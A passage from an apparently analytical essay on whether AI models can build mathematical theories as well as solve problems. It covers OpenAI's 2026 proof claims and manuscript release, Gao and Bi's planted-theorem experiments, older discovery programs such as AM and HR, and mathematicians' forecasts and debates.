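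OpenAI's agents had also solved the Euler problem without a force, which Alpöge and Buckmaster had not done. Bubeck said the agents had used totally different methods. The model therefore probably did not just copy the drafts. A weaker influence, such as training data that made a forced blowup seem promising, is harder to exclude. OpenAI offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge its prompts, but only its training records could show whether their sessions had shaped the model.

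Even if the model had no help from the drafts, its method drew on published work in convex integration and fluid instability. A lot of admired human mathematics also recombines known ideas, however. The proof is good evidence that AI systems can devise a long, original strategy for a well-defined problem. It is weaker evidence that they can create concepts that reorganise a subject, because the cone has so far been used in only one construction.

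### The release of 6 October

Later in September OpenAI said that an internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems, without naming them. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts on GitHub. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families, which may each include a main result, other proofs of it and its consequences. The manuscripts came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems.

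If each family answered one problem, the model produced a publishable result for about 9% of the problems. The true success rate could be higher, because a family might settle several problems and OpenAI left out results it didn't consider significant enough, or lower, because some of the manuscripts may turn out to be wrong. Still, OpenAI gave a rough denominator this time, which it didn't do for Astra's ten results in August.

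The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, citing Scientific American, reports that nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt. The average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Using one agent and one prompt avoids the main difficulty in interpreting the Navier–Stokes proof, which is that staff moved agents and ideas around for days. But OpenAI did not publish the prompts, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. A prompt might have contained only the problem, or also hinted at whether to look for a proof or a counterexample.

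### Three of the claimed results

One manuscript contains a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns a set of items, each of which must be given one of k colours. Each rule links two items, and choosing a colour for either one fixes the colour of the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, it is easy to find by trying each of the k colours on one item and following the rules from there. Khot conjectured that the problem becomes very hard when the best colouring obeys nearly all the rules but not every one. With enough colours, it would be NP-hard even to distinguish a set in which some colouring obeys 99% of the rules from one in which no colouring obeys more than 1%, which means that no fast method exists unless P = NP.

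A proof would settle many other questions at once. One is how close a fast method can come to splitting a network into two parts with as many links as possible between them. The best known fast method guarantees about 88% of the maximum, and researchers showed years ago that if the conjecture is true, no fast method can guarantee more unless P = NP. One proof could therefore complete a research programme, but one that people had built, since Khot posed the conjecture and others worked out what would follow from it. The model would have supplied the last and perhaps hardest piece, which was already a well-defined problem when the model began work on it.

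A second manuscript concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the primes are spread. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter have real part 1/2. The manuscript claims that none has a real part above 7/8. No one had previously proved that any strip of fixed width next to the line with real part 1 is free of zeros. If the claim is right, the usual estimate for the number of primes below x is wrong by at most about x^(7/8), compared with x^(1/2) under the Riemann hypothesis. For x = 10^16, these bounds are 10^14 and 10^8, ignoring smaller factors.

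If the November proof of the full Riemann hypothesis is correct, the October claim is true whether or not its own argument works, and the manuscript matters mainly for any method in it that people can use elsewhere. Mathematicians who read it now have little reason to care about the answer, so their interest would be a fairly good test of whether the model produced a useful idea. The result is one of the exceptions to OpenAI's fixed procedure, and people edited the write-up to make it easier to read.

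Another exception is a claimed proof of the Hodge conjecture for a special class of shapes called *abelian varieties with complex multiplication*. The full conjecture, also a Millennium problem, concerns shapes defined by polynomial equations. Some features of these shapes look as though they come from smaller shapes inside them, also defined by polynomials, and the conjecture is that they always do. An abelian variety is a shape whose points one can add together, and complex multiplication means that it has unusually many symmetries that respect addition.

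The curve y² = x³ − x is a simple example. Sending each point (x, y) to (−x, iy), where i² = −1, gives another point on the curve. Doing this twice gives (x, −y), which is the negative of the original point under the curve's addition, so the symmetry behaves like multiplication by i. The Hodge conjecture is easy for single curves and becomes difficult in higher dimensions.

James Milne proved in 1999 that this case of the Hodge conjecture would imply the Tate conjecture for abelian varieties over finite fields. As with Unique Games, a proof would have wide consequences largely because of theory that people had already built around the conjecture. The number of questions a proof settles is therefore a poor measure of how much theory the proof itself contains. A better measure is whether its definitions or intermediate results help with problems that nobody had already connected to it.

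### Errors and missing checks

Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that on 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof, leaving 719. OpenAI also revised 14 others to repair arguments or clarify their conditions. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version at that point, so most had proofs that no machine had checked. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it counts only errors found within a day or so of release.

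OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about how to publish the results. The group had urged AI companies to disclose their models, prompts and computing costs. OpenAI gave estimates of the computing power but did not name the model or disclose the prompts. The group has not endorsed the findings. It described the release as the start of a process, because people still need time to understand the work and connect it to what they already know, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026).

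Specialists also have to check how original each result is, a concern after OpenAI's mistaken claim about ten Erdős problems the year before. Originality is somewhat less of a concern for the *FrontierMath Erdős* problems that OpenAI's October proofs settled, because Bloom had chosen them from those still open in August.

OpenAI published shortened summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the 372 families. These could show whether the model invents and tests definitions or mostly searches through known techniques, although OpenAI chose which ten to publish and how to shorten them. The unsuccessful attempts might be even more informative. Terence Tao argued in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery* that dead ends often lead to later breakthroughs. More than 3,000 of the problems probably led to no published result. If the model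 failed mostly on problems that experts expect to need new concepts, that would support the claim that its abilities to build theories and to solve well-defined problems differ widely. Failures spread evenly across kinds of problem would count against that claim.

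## Controlled experiments on whether models can form theories

When a model solves an open problem, it is hard to tell how much of the idea it had already read. An experimenter can avoid this by devising a theorem that nobody has published, giving a model problems that the theorem would make easy, and seeing whether the model works out the theorem. Gao and Bi (2026) did this at Meta in *What Is a Theory Worth to an LLM Solver?*, and also measured how much being given a theory helps a model.

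### What a theory saves

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin until the sequence HTHT appears. The direct way to find the average number of tosses is to keep track of how much of the pattern the latest tosses match. Let E₀, E₁, E₂ and E₃ be the average number of further tosses needed when 0, 1, 2 or 3 letters match. Then:

- E₀ = 1 + ½E₀ + ½E₁
- E₁ = 1 + ½E₁ + ½E₂
- E₂ = 1 + ½E₀ + ½E₃
- E₃ = 1 + ½E₁

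The last equation, for example, describes the position after HTH. A tail completes the pattern, and a head leaves only one matching letter. Solving the four equations gives E₀ = 20. A pattern of ten letters would need ten equations.

John Conway found that the average number of coin tosses needed to see a pattern is the sum of 2^k over every length k at which the pattern's first k letters are the same as its last k. HTHT starts and ends with HT, and the whole pattern matches itself, so its average is 4 + 16 = 20. HH has matches of length 1 and 2, so it takes 6 tosses on average, while HT matches only at its full length and takes 4.

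A betting argument explains the rule. Before each toss, a new gambler arrives with $1 and bets everything at fair odds on H, then on T, then H, then T, leaving after any loss. When HTHT appears, the gambler who arrived four tosses ago has $16, the one who arrived two tosses ago has $4, and the others have nothing. The bets are fair, so on average the gamblers have brought in as much as they now hold. They brought $1 per toss and hold $20, so the average wait is 20 tosses.

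A similar rule gives the odds in a race between two patterns. AB is the sum of 2^k over every length k at which the last k letters of A are the first k letters of B. The odds that B appears before A are (AA − AB) to (BB − BA). If A is HH and B is TH, the odds are (6 − 0) to (4 − 2), or 3 to 1. This is correct because HH can come first only if the first two tosses are heads.

Gao and Bi gave 160 problems of these kinds to Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, with a limit of 12,000 tokens per attempt. It solved 37% of them on an average attempt, and 83% when the prompt also explained Conway's method. Gao and Bi padded every prompt to the same length, so the extra text alone can't explain the improvement. Neither an unrelated theory of the same length nor worked solutions that used the right method made a real difference, so the model needed the general rule.

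The theory helped mostly by shortening the work. A typical correct solution shrank from 10,200 tokens to 6,300, and the share of attempts that ran out of tokens fell from 59% to 14%. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the model solved 65% without the theory and 91% with it. A stronger model, Qwen3.6-27B, solved 88% without it when allowed 64,000 tokens, and the theory added only seven percentage points. Gao and Bi also tried a standard theorem about counting colourings up to symmetry, but it hardly helped even a much smaller model, because the solvers had already learned it.

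### Three planted theorems

Conway's rule is well known, so a model that seems to discover it may be reproducing it from its training data. Gao and Bi therefore invented three random processes and proved a theorem about each.

The easiest problem to explain involves a box of particles that collide in randomly chosen pairs. Each collision carries a penalty, and the pair either vanishes or turns into another pair. The goal is to find the average total penalty by the time the box is empty. In a simplified version, every pair vanishes, and the penalty is 2 for two reds, 3 for a red and a blue, and 4 for two blues. If each red has weight 1 and each blue has weight 2, the penalty for each collision equals the weight it removes. The total penalty for a box with four reds and two blues is then 8, whatever order they collide in.

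The planted theorem extends this to pairs that may change into other pairs. It requires weights for which the penalty for each kind of collision equals the average drop in total weight. If the penalty for a red and a blue colliding were 5 in the simplified version, no weights would fit. About a fifth of the test problems were traps like this, in which the theorem doesn't apply and using it anyway gives a predictable wrong answer.

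The other two processes use a ring of coloured beads. In one, neighbouring beads change three at a time, and the theorem gives the conditions under which their colours become independent in the long run. In the other, they change in pairs, at rates that also depend on the beads on either side. The long-run probability of an arrangement is then proportional to a product of factors, one for each pair of neighbours, and the theorem gives a condition that determines the factors.

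The experiment tested two models as theory writers, Qwen3-32B and the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507. Before showing them any problems, Gao and Bi described each process and asked what the models knew or could guess about it. None of the answers contained a planted theorem. Each model then received about 30 problems with answers, ran code to explore them, and wrote a note of up to two pages explaining how to solve new problems of the same kind. It did this three times for each process. Qwen3-14B then tried new problems with each note in its prompt.

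Gao and Bi measured each set of notes by its recovery ratio:

R = (accuracy with the notes − accuracy with no theory) / (accuracy with the true theorem − accuracy with no theory)

For the beads that change in threes, the solver averaged 47.3% accuracy with the larger model's notes, compared with 2% without a theory and 78% with the true theorem. The recovery ratio is (0.473 − 0.02)/(0.78 − 0.02), or about 60%. The table gives the larger model's results on problems that were not traps. The solver had 12,000 tokens in the first row and 32,000 in the others.

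| Problems | No theory | General hint | True theorem | With each of the three notes | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beads changing in threes | 2% | 8% | 78% | 40%, 43%, 59% | 60% |
| Beads changing in pairs | about 0% | 1% | 82% | all about 0% | 0.3% |
| Colliding particles | 37% | 72% | 100% | 1%, 100%, 99% | 48% |
| Waiting times (Conway's theorem) | 56% | 60% | 91% | 74%, 96%, 82% | 81% |

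The 48% for colliding particles combines the results of three notes that differed greatly in quality. Two stated the theorem completely and worked as well as the original, while the third gave a wrong formula that made the solver perform far worse than it did with no theory. Testing the notes on some of the training problems would probably have exposed the bad one. Gao and Bi used such a test to choose among a smaller model's notes on waiting times, and the scores predicted later performance very well. For the particles, however, a general hint to look for an invariant (a quantity that stays the same) helped more than the average note, so the result missed the success criterion they had set in advance.

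The ratio can also understate what a model has found. Two of the three notes on beads changing in threes contained the planted condition. Their rules, applied literally, gave the right answer on every ordinary test problem and rejected every trap, but the solver often ran out of tokens while using the notes. The smaller model wrote the best note for this process, with a recovery of 89%. Its other two notes were poor, so it seems to have been able to find the theorem, but less reliably than the larger model.

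For the waiting times, Gao and Bi can't rule out memory, because the larger model had already named Conway in two of its four answers to the earlier questions.

### The right form without its condition

The larger model failed on the beads that change in pairs, but two of its three notes contained the right kind of formula, a product of factors for neighbouring pairs. It had not suggested this formula before seeing the data, so it had learned something. It did not find the condition that determines the factors. In one note, it tried to calculate them by assuming that each change happens as often as its reverse, but this gave the wrong factors, and the solver got nothing right.

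A theory may be harder to find when it contradicts a model's first guess, which could explain this failure. Both models had guessed beforehand that the colours of the beads would be independent. This was right for the beads changing in threes, so the models only had to find out when it held. For the beads changing in pairs, they had to replace the guess and then find a condition for the replacement. Three processes are too few to confirm this explanation, but it would be worth testing with theorems that depart from a model's first guess by different amounts.

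How the experimenters asked for a theory also mattered. In an early version of the experiment, the models could write their notes without running any code, and they produced guesses. Gao and Bi then refused any note until the model had run code at least three times, which they call their most important change. They also began to include a complete problem in the prompt, so running code may not explain all of the improvement. Still, a model that fails to produce a theory may not have looked for one. The same caution applies to *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, which tested models on randomly chosen conjectures and found that they wrote many lemmas but introduced very few definitions. Those models had to settle the conjectures but were not required to look for useful concepts first.

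Some of the missing pieces were in different notes. On the waiting-time problems, one model found the rule for races between patterns, and another found how long it takes for either of two patterns to appear. The best single note recovered 47% of the benefit of the full theory. Gao and Bi combined the correct pieces by hand and recovered 84%. When they gave a large model 12 notes and the training problems and asked it to merge the notes, it recovered 61%. A smaller model recovered 31%, and choosing the best existing note for each type of problem recovered 28%. Larger models therefore seem to be better at putting a theory together from partial ones.

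### How far the experiment reaches

Gao and Bi conclude that the value of a theory is the reasoning it saves. They gave Qwen3.6-27B a budget of 64,000 tokens for problems about beads changing in threes. Without a theory, it finished only 58% of its attempts, but all of those were correct. With the theorem, it finished 99%. On problems like these, a system that can't build theories could compensate with more computing power.

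That substitution can't work for all of mathematics. Barkeshli and colleagues report that the longest proof in Mathlib, at about 600 lines, would grow to a length of around 10¹⁰⁴ if written out as a tree using only Lean's basic terms. No computer could work through a proof that long. The proof is feasible only because it uses definitions built on other definitions, whereas the theories in Gao and Bi's experiment only had to save a few tens of thousands of tokens.

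The experiment also required less of the models than theory-building usually requires of people. The theorems were short and used familiar ideas such as independence and invariants. Each set of problems had a hidden structure, and the models were told to find it. Galois had no assurance that a single idea would explain which equations have solutions in radicals, and he needed a new kind of object to explain it. Still, Gao and Bi show that some models can find an unpublished general law and the conditions under which it holds, which is evidence against the view that language models can only repeat theories they have read.

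The result is weaker evidence on whether this ability is separable from problem-solving. The larger model recovered more than the smaller one on two of the three planted theorems, and both failed on the third. One would expect this if the two abilities improve together, but the models also differ in size and training. All the models used were open, and the larger theory-writing model dates from July 2025, so the strongest models of late 2026 might do much better.

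Results from older models need even more caution. *Mathematics for and by human cognition* (2026) describes an experiment by Zeng and colleagues in which GPT-2 could not form the concept of zero from its language training but learned it quickly from a few examples. Because GPT-2 came out in 2019, its failure is poor evidence about today's models, but the experiment shows that a system can easily learn a concept that it could not come up with itself.

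### AM and HR

Programs were inventing mathematical concepts decades before language models existed. Douglas Lenat's AM, from the mid-1970s, started with incomplete descriptions of simple ideas about sets, such as union. About 250 rules of thumb added small tasks to a queue, with reasons for doing each one, and judged the results. If prime numbers had proved useful, for example, AM might add a task to generalise them. Lenat's *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* reports that AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts in an hour, including the natural numbers and arithmetic. It also arrived at the theorem that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way.

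AM never became an automated mathematician, and many of its other concepts were useless. For example, one operation checked whether x equaled y and inserted the answer, true or false, into z. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in a paper also called *AM*, complained that the program's techniques were obscure despite its impressive performance.

Lenat at first thought that AM had stalled because it couldn't invent new rules of thumb for the new subjects it reached. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (Lenat and Brown, 1983) gave another explanation, based on AM's use of short Lisp programs to store its concepts. Small changes to those programs often produced meaningful mathematics. For example, a Lisp program can test whether two lists are equal by comparing their first items and then doing the same with the rest of each list. Deleting the comparison leaves a program that tests whether the lists have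 the same length, which is a good start on the idea of number.

Much of the program's success therefore came from Lisp. In other subjects, random changes to a program usually produced nonsense, so Lenat had to design a new language for his next program, Eurisko. Haase (1987) concluded in *Discovery Systems* that a discovery program needs a close match between the form of its representations and their meaning. The same problem affects any attempt to measure invention today, because a concept that looks new may be only a small change away in the system's language.

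Simon Colton's program HR, described in 2000, made those steps explicit. It built new concepts from old ones with a small set of production rules. Starting from the relation x × z = y, one rule keeps the pairs x and y for which some z exists, which defines "x divides y". Another counts how many x divide a given y. A third fixes that count at 2, which gives the prime numbers, three steps from multiplication. HR scored its concepts with human-written measures, such as how few steps a concept took to build and how many later concepts used it.

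### Learning which concepts are interesting

FERMAT, the framework described earlier, extends HR's approach and replaces its hand-written scores with learned ones. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* tested these on a list of 180 definitions, conjectures and theorems from a number theory textbook. Each run started with basic arithmetic and lasted 60 seconds, and the score was the average number of items it found:

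| How the program chose what to develop | Items found |
|---|---|
| At random | 4.4 |
| Scores written by GPT-4o in one attempt (average) | 6.5 |
| HR's best measure, fewest steps | 8.6 |
| Scores improved by FunSearch's method | 22.4 |
| The same, with a library of reusable parts | 24.0 |

The program found nearly three times as many items with the learned scores as with HR's best measure. However, the search for good scores used the same textbook list as the final comparison, an advantage HR's measures didn't have. We don't know how well the learned scores would do on an area of mathematics left out of the search. The program also found definitions more easily than conjectures. By the time it reached prime numbers, it had usually accumulated so many other concepts that it struggled to do anything useful with the primes.

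The library in the last row is an example of *library learning*, in which a system saves useful parts of earlier solutions as named functions. DreamCoder and Lilo, two systems that write programs, look for fragments that many of their solutions share. As with definitions that shorten proofs, they value a new function by how much it shortens the existing programs, minus its own length. This measure does not count any use the function might have in later work.

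A library can also hinder progress. Its small advantage in the table is well within the variation between runs. From two other starting points, the version with a library improved faster at first but then stalled and ended slightly behind the version without one. The researchers think the saved parts made it harder for the language model to propose anything different. If so, an abstraction that speeds up current work can also make it harder to find new abstractions.

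Gangloff instead learned a score from theorems that mathematicians had listed or named as important. The score is higher for theorems whose proofs are long relative to their statements, especially when the proofs depend on many layers of earlier results from several fields. A score learned from one formal library, Mathlib, ranked the theorems in another, Metamath, almost as well as a score fitted to Metamath itself. Mathematicians in different communities therefore seem to agree to some extent about which theorems matter.

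The score was much worse at distinguishing between versions of the same result. Gangloff had a language model write duller variants of important theorems, such as special cases and weaker statements. Without clues from the surrounding text, the score identified the real theorem 33% of the time, compared with 21% for random guessing, and this advantage disappeared on kinds of variant it had not seen in training. Scores learned from theorems were also almost useless for ranking definitions. Building a theory requires choosing how to state ideas and which definitions to adopt, so the existing measures would be a weak guide.

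### Systems that propose conjectures

Several recent systems use language models to propose conjectures, and some also produce new concepts. *Moonshine* (2026) presents an agent that started from the Jacobian conjecture, studied a class of neural networks, and formulated a related statement about them, the Neural Jacobian Conjecture, rather than trying to prove or disprove the original. HypothesiX, the agent in *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (2026), also looks for conjectures and may define new objects to state them. These systems show that language models can do more than answer questions people have already posed, but producing a conjecture is much easier than producing one that mathematicians will want to work on.

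The developers of HypothesiX want its conjectures to be important enough to start new research, which can only be confirmed later. *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (2026) instead has a reviewing agent score each conjecture from 1 to 3 for interest, ambition and the need for new methods. A 3 for methods means that a proof would need fundamentally new ideas, which is hard to judge in advance. For example, a mostly familiar method disproved the unit distance conjecture.

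Many systems look for concrete objects, partly because concepts are hard to judge. *Can LLM generate interesting mathematical research problems?* (2026) ranks new concepts as the highest form of mathematical creativity but notes that objects are easier to verify. Axiom's *Attacking Hard Open Problems* (2025) describes how one of the company's teams looks for objects with PatternBoost, a method that generates many examples, trains a model on the best ones, and uses that model to generate better examples. PatternBoost produced counterexamples to a 30-year-old conjecture in graph theory.

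Axiom argues that language models will not discover the next Galois theory, because their training pushes them towards combinations of what they have read. The company was promoting its own approach, and it wrote before the main results of 2026. Its criticism also applies at least as well to PatternBoost, which searches for objects of a type people chose in advance.

*MECA* (2026) uses a more objective test. It gives an agent the research direction of a published article, but not the article itself, and checks whether the agent reaches the same conclusion. It then tests the agent's conjectures through separate attempts to prove and refute them. The published conclusion gives evaluators a known target, but an agent that found a better idea than the article's would get no credit for it. A conclusion may also be easier to reach when the research direction already contains the right concepts.

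To get around this last problem, Barkeshli and colleagues suggest training a language model only on mathematics written before a certain date and comparing its discoveries with what people found afterwards. A model trained only on texts from 1825 or earlier could not have learned about Galois's groups from a textbook. Very little mathematical text survives from before then compared with modern training data, so a later date would be more practical. The experiment could test whether a model comes up with a concept that people later found useful, without giving it the vocabulary they developed only after they had the concept.

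## What mathematicians judge, and how well their judgements have held up

There are no good measures of theory-building yet, so the evidence that models are bad at it is mostly the opinions of mathematicians who use them. Some of these mathematicians have also made predictions about AI that can now be checked.

In a February 2026 essay, Daniel Litt judged that models were worse at making definitions and asking questions than at answering well-posed questions, but he saw no sign that the first two were impossible for them. He has also been unusually open about his errors. He wrote in the same essay that models had done better on First Proof than he had predicted. In March 2025 he had bet Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers on its own that were as good as the best few of 2025, at a cost comparable to human experts'. Litt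 gave odds of 3:1, which made sense only if he thought his chance of winning was above 75%. Eleven months later he expected to lose, so his estimate had fallen below 50%.

Litt's views on what holds models back have changed less. After models reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, he listed obstacles such as long-term planning, consistency and unclear rewards. Willison (2025) quotes him as saying that an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. Sixteen months later, a mathematician working with Claude released such a proof. This shows how quickly such a judgement can become outdated, though it doesn't refute Litt, who was judging what the Olympiad results showed and gave no date.

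In early 2026 he told Epoch AI, in *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, that the biggest obstacle was the length of the task. He said models could do nothing that takes a person six months, and he didn't think mathematics was special in this. If he was right, models may be bad at building theories mainly because it takes so long, and whatever lets them work for longer should help them both build theories and solve problems. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, a partial test of this, would surely have taken a person more than six months, yet its only new concept seems tailored to that construction. This suggests that length isn't the only obstacle, although a single proof is weak evidence.

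Litt seems unsure what else is missing. He told Castelvecchi in May that he was puzzled that models weren't already making big discoveries, given their superhuman knowledge and strong reasoning. He said that because nobody knows what makes a human mathematician good, nobody knows whether people have some "secret sauce". He still thought the sceptics were wrong about AI's potential. In *The Mathematician's Guide to AI*, an interview posted on 1 September, Li and Litt (2026) discussed what models still lacked, including the ability to build theories and find the right questions.

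### Other judgements about what models can do

Other people's judgements have a mixed record. The examples below come from *From Solvers to Research*, Castelvecchi's article, The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026) and an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *AI and the future of math*.

| Judgement | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
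| Gold at the Olympiad will be one more benchmark, not a sign of general intelligence (Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos) | 2023 | Models reached gold in 2025, and Patel thinks Sanderson was right |
| AI could be a reliable co-author in mathematical research by 2026 (Terence Tao) | 2023 | The Decoder considers this accurate |
| AI is useful mainly for writing and transcription (Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields medallist) | December 2025 | By August 2026 he found that models surpassed him on some tasks |
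| Google's models cannot yet write 100-page proofs (Thang Luong of Google DeepMind) | May 2026 | OpenAI announced a 166-page proof in September |
| The Millennium problems are as far out of reach for AI as for people (The Decoder) | August 2026 | OpenAI claimed one of them about a month later |

Nobody has systematically collected mathematicians' judgements of AI, and striking mistakes are easier to remember than unremarkable correct judgements. Still, the sceptical judgements that became outdated fastest were about how well models prove things or help with everyday research tasks. This is a good reason to doubt claims that a particular well-defined problem is beyond AI. It is weaker evidence about theory-building, where sceptics have not yet had to make a comparable concession.

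People at AI companies have also acknowledged a gap. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026) describes a meeting that included researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, where there was rough consensus that defining the right concepts, understanding why proofs work and deciding which questions matter were still human work. Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, told Castelvecchi that people would choose the problems "for a while". These researchers have a commercial reason to exaggerate what models can do, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that the gap was real in the spring of 2026.

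By August some people thought this view was out of date. *AI in mathematics 2026*, by a postdoctoral researcher in Madrid (kubuondr, 2026), contrasted the claim that AI could "execute but not decide direction" with the news that a Fields medallist was leaving academia for OpenAI. But the medallist's decision is evidence of what he expected AI to do, and doesn't show whether models could already choose a direction.

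### The August article and the two months after it

Schneier on Security's August article claimed that the models of the time were nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians, and that no AI had yet developed a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem.

The comparison with academics has held up poorly, at least for well-defined problems. The article called the AI results up to then "relatively low-hanging fruit". That description would not fit the proofs of a forced Navier–Stokes blowup and the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI claimed in September and October, if those proofs are correct.

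The claim about frameworks has held up so far, since mathematicians have not widely adopted a framework from any of the autumn's results. But two months was too short to test the claim much, because specialists had only started reading the October manuscripts. Those manuscripts could contain a new framework that no one had yet recognised.

The article's prediction that AI would close this gap fairly soon allowed for anything from a few months to a few decades. Such a wide range is sensible given how little anyone knows, but it means that almost nothing in the next few years could count against the prediction.

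### The more confident forecasts

In 2020 the AI researcher Christian Szegedy predicted that computers would overtake people at proving theorems by 2030, as they had at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) recalls that mathematicians took this for a joke, since it extrapolated from two data points, and that it now looks conservative. Szegedy deserves credit for the forecast, although two data points were a poor basis for it. Chess, Go and theorem-proving all have fixed rules and results that a program can check, so even if he turns out to be right, his forecast is only about well-defined problems.

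Luong told Castelvecchi in May that he hoped AI and mathematicians could jointly win a Fields Medal by 2030. The International Mathematical Union awards the medal every four years, so this could only happen at the 2030 awards. A joint win would be an imperfect test of AI's ability to build theories, because the human winner might have supplied the theory. Luong also said at Stanford that it was "not quite precise" to claim that AI had conquered mathematics.

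Sébastien Bubeck's forecast is more relevant to theory-building but gives no date. He told Castelvecchi that a year earlier, people had thought some fundamental obstruction might stop language models from ever going beyond their training data. He and others now think it is only a matter of time before AI contributes on its own at the level of the greatest mathematicians, and then surpasses them. The results since May are evidence against such an obstruction. But the greatest mathematicians also created new subjects, and no model has yet done anything comparable, so that part of his forecast remains untested.

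Jacob Tsimerman, the Fields medallist who went to OpenAI, gave the shortest forecast. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes him as saying in July that AI would be better than mathematicians at doing mathematics "within two years". In May he had described what would happen if the two abilities were completely separate, imagining an oracle that could settle any statement but could not make definitions. A mathematician would immediately ask it a thousand questions, he said, and the work would be very different from mathematics today.

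Tsimerman's oracle would speed up theory-building even though it only answers questions. Someone choosing among ten definitions could test each against a hundred expected theorems and drop the definitions that failed. People now often spend months or years finding out that a definition doesn't work. Such a system could therefore lead to more new theory, as long as people kept proposing the definitions.

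### What mathematics is for

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields Medal winners published a letter called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight (The Straits Times, *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, 2026). They also feared that the "mass production" of proofs would endanger the human culture of mathematics (Howlett, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, 2026).

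The medallists' claim is about the purpose of mathematics, and it would stand even if a model could build theories better than anyone. They want people to understand mathematics, so a brilliant theory that no person understood would not satisfy them. According to the translation in Digi24's *Cei mai mari 25 de matematicieni ai lumii avertizează asupra amenințării AI*, they also conceded that models can now solve major open problems in many areas. The letter therefore doesn't show that its 25 signatories think AI can't build theories.

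The medallists wrote in their letter that the solution of a famous problem had always been a clear sign of interesting new ideas and methods. If models are solving famous problems without new ideas, a solution is no longer a reliable sign of them, which is what one would expect if solving problems and building theories are separate abilities. But the ideas may be present in proofs that nobody has yet made readable, as part of the Navier–Stokes mechanism was before Lei and Ren rewrote it.

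Tao, who signed the letter, said in his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians that after a proof is found, people still have to check it, explain it clearly, understand it, and eventually build it into textbooks and broader theories. At Stanford he had earlier used the term "proof digestion" for simplifying a proof, explaining it, and connecting it to past work and future directions. His test of whether a proof had been digested was whether someone could give a talk about it and take questions. On this account, much theory-building happens after a problem is solved, so a large number of new correct proofs could leave mathematicians with more theory-building to do.

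Tao put the point more strongly in *Math 2.0*, a lecture at Caltech on 9 October. The Indian Express quotes him as saying that further "blind optimization of problem-solving alone" was now actively harmful to mathematics. He compared open problems to lighthouses, which guide exploration but are not its destination, and warned that reaching them too quickly with automated tools could cut the exploration short.

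None of this depends on AI being bad at theory. But in a later lecture at Harvard, Tao also relied on a claim about ability. Soha's *'Thần đồng toán học' Terence Tao kêu gọi chuyển sang Toán học* reports that he wanted people to leave the technical search for solutions to AI and concentrate on what they do far better than AI, including asking new questions and explaining why theorems are true. This advice would have to change if models caught up at that work.

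Two replies to the medallists' letter, published in Proofs and Prompts as *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), show why the claims need separating. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, mostly disputed the claim about purpose. He argued that mathematicians already use theorems they have not fully digested and that what counts as understanding has changed before, so the medallists' objections "will not age well". M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agreed with the medallists that understanding is the goal, but asked why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems and remain bad at the rest.

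### Has anyone defined new theory well enough to test it?

The objection that sceptics raise the standard after each success is only partly fair. People once doubted that models could go beyond their training data, then said that models only found counterexamples, and now say that models haven't built a framework. But Gowers wrote about theory-building in 2000, and First Proof's organisers stressed definitions and conjectures before they had any results to explain away.

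Opinions about which problems need new theory have been less stable. Tao, for example, expected that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need new mathematics or new connections. If specialists now find neither in the proof, the problem may never have needed new theory, or they may be applying a stricter standard to a model than they would to a person. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which explanation is right.

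It can also be hard to say who had an idea when a program produces a structure and people recognise it. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes how, in October 2025, five mathematicians used AlphaEvolve to study the ways of ordering a deck of cards. Certain swaps lead from one ordering up to another, and everything between the two is called an interval. The team wanted intervals that were as complicated as possible by a particular measure. AlphaEvolve wrote about 50 lines of code, and Jordan Ellenberg, one of the team, noticed that only about five were needed when the number of cards was a power of two. The team then realised that in these cases the intervals formed enormous hypercubes (higher-dimensional versions of a cube), which nobody had asked for or expected.

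Peter Sarnak, a number theorist, has proposed a more definite test, which *From Solvers to Research* calls the "AlphaZero Test". A theorem prover would have to decide the Ramanujan conjecture from its elementary statement, without any outside data or theory. The conjecture concerns the coefficients obtained by multiplying out

q(1 − q)²⁴(1 − q²)²⁴(1 − q³)²⁴… = q − 24q² + 252q³ − 1472q⁴ + …

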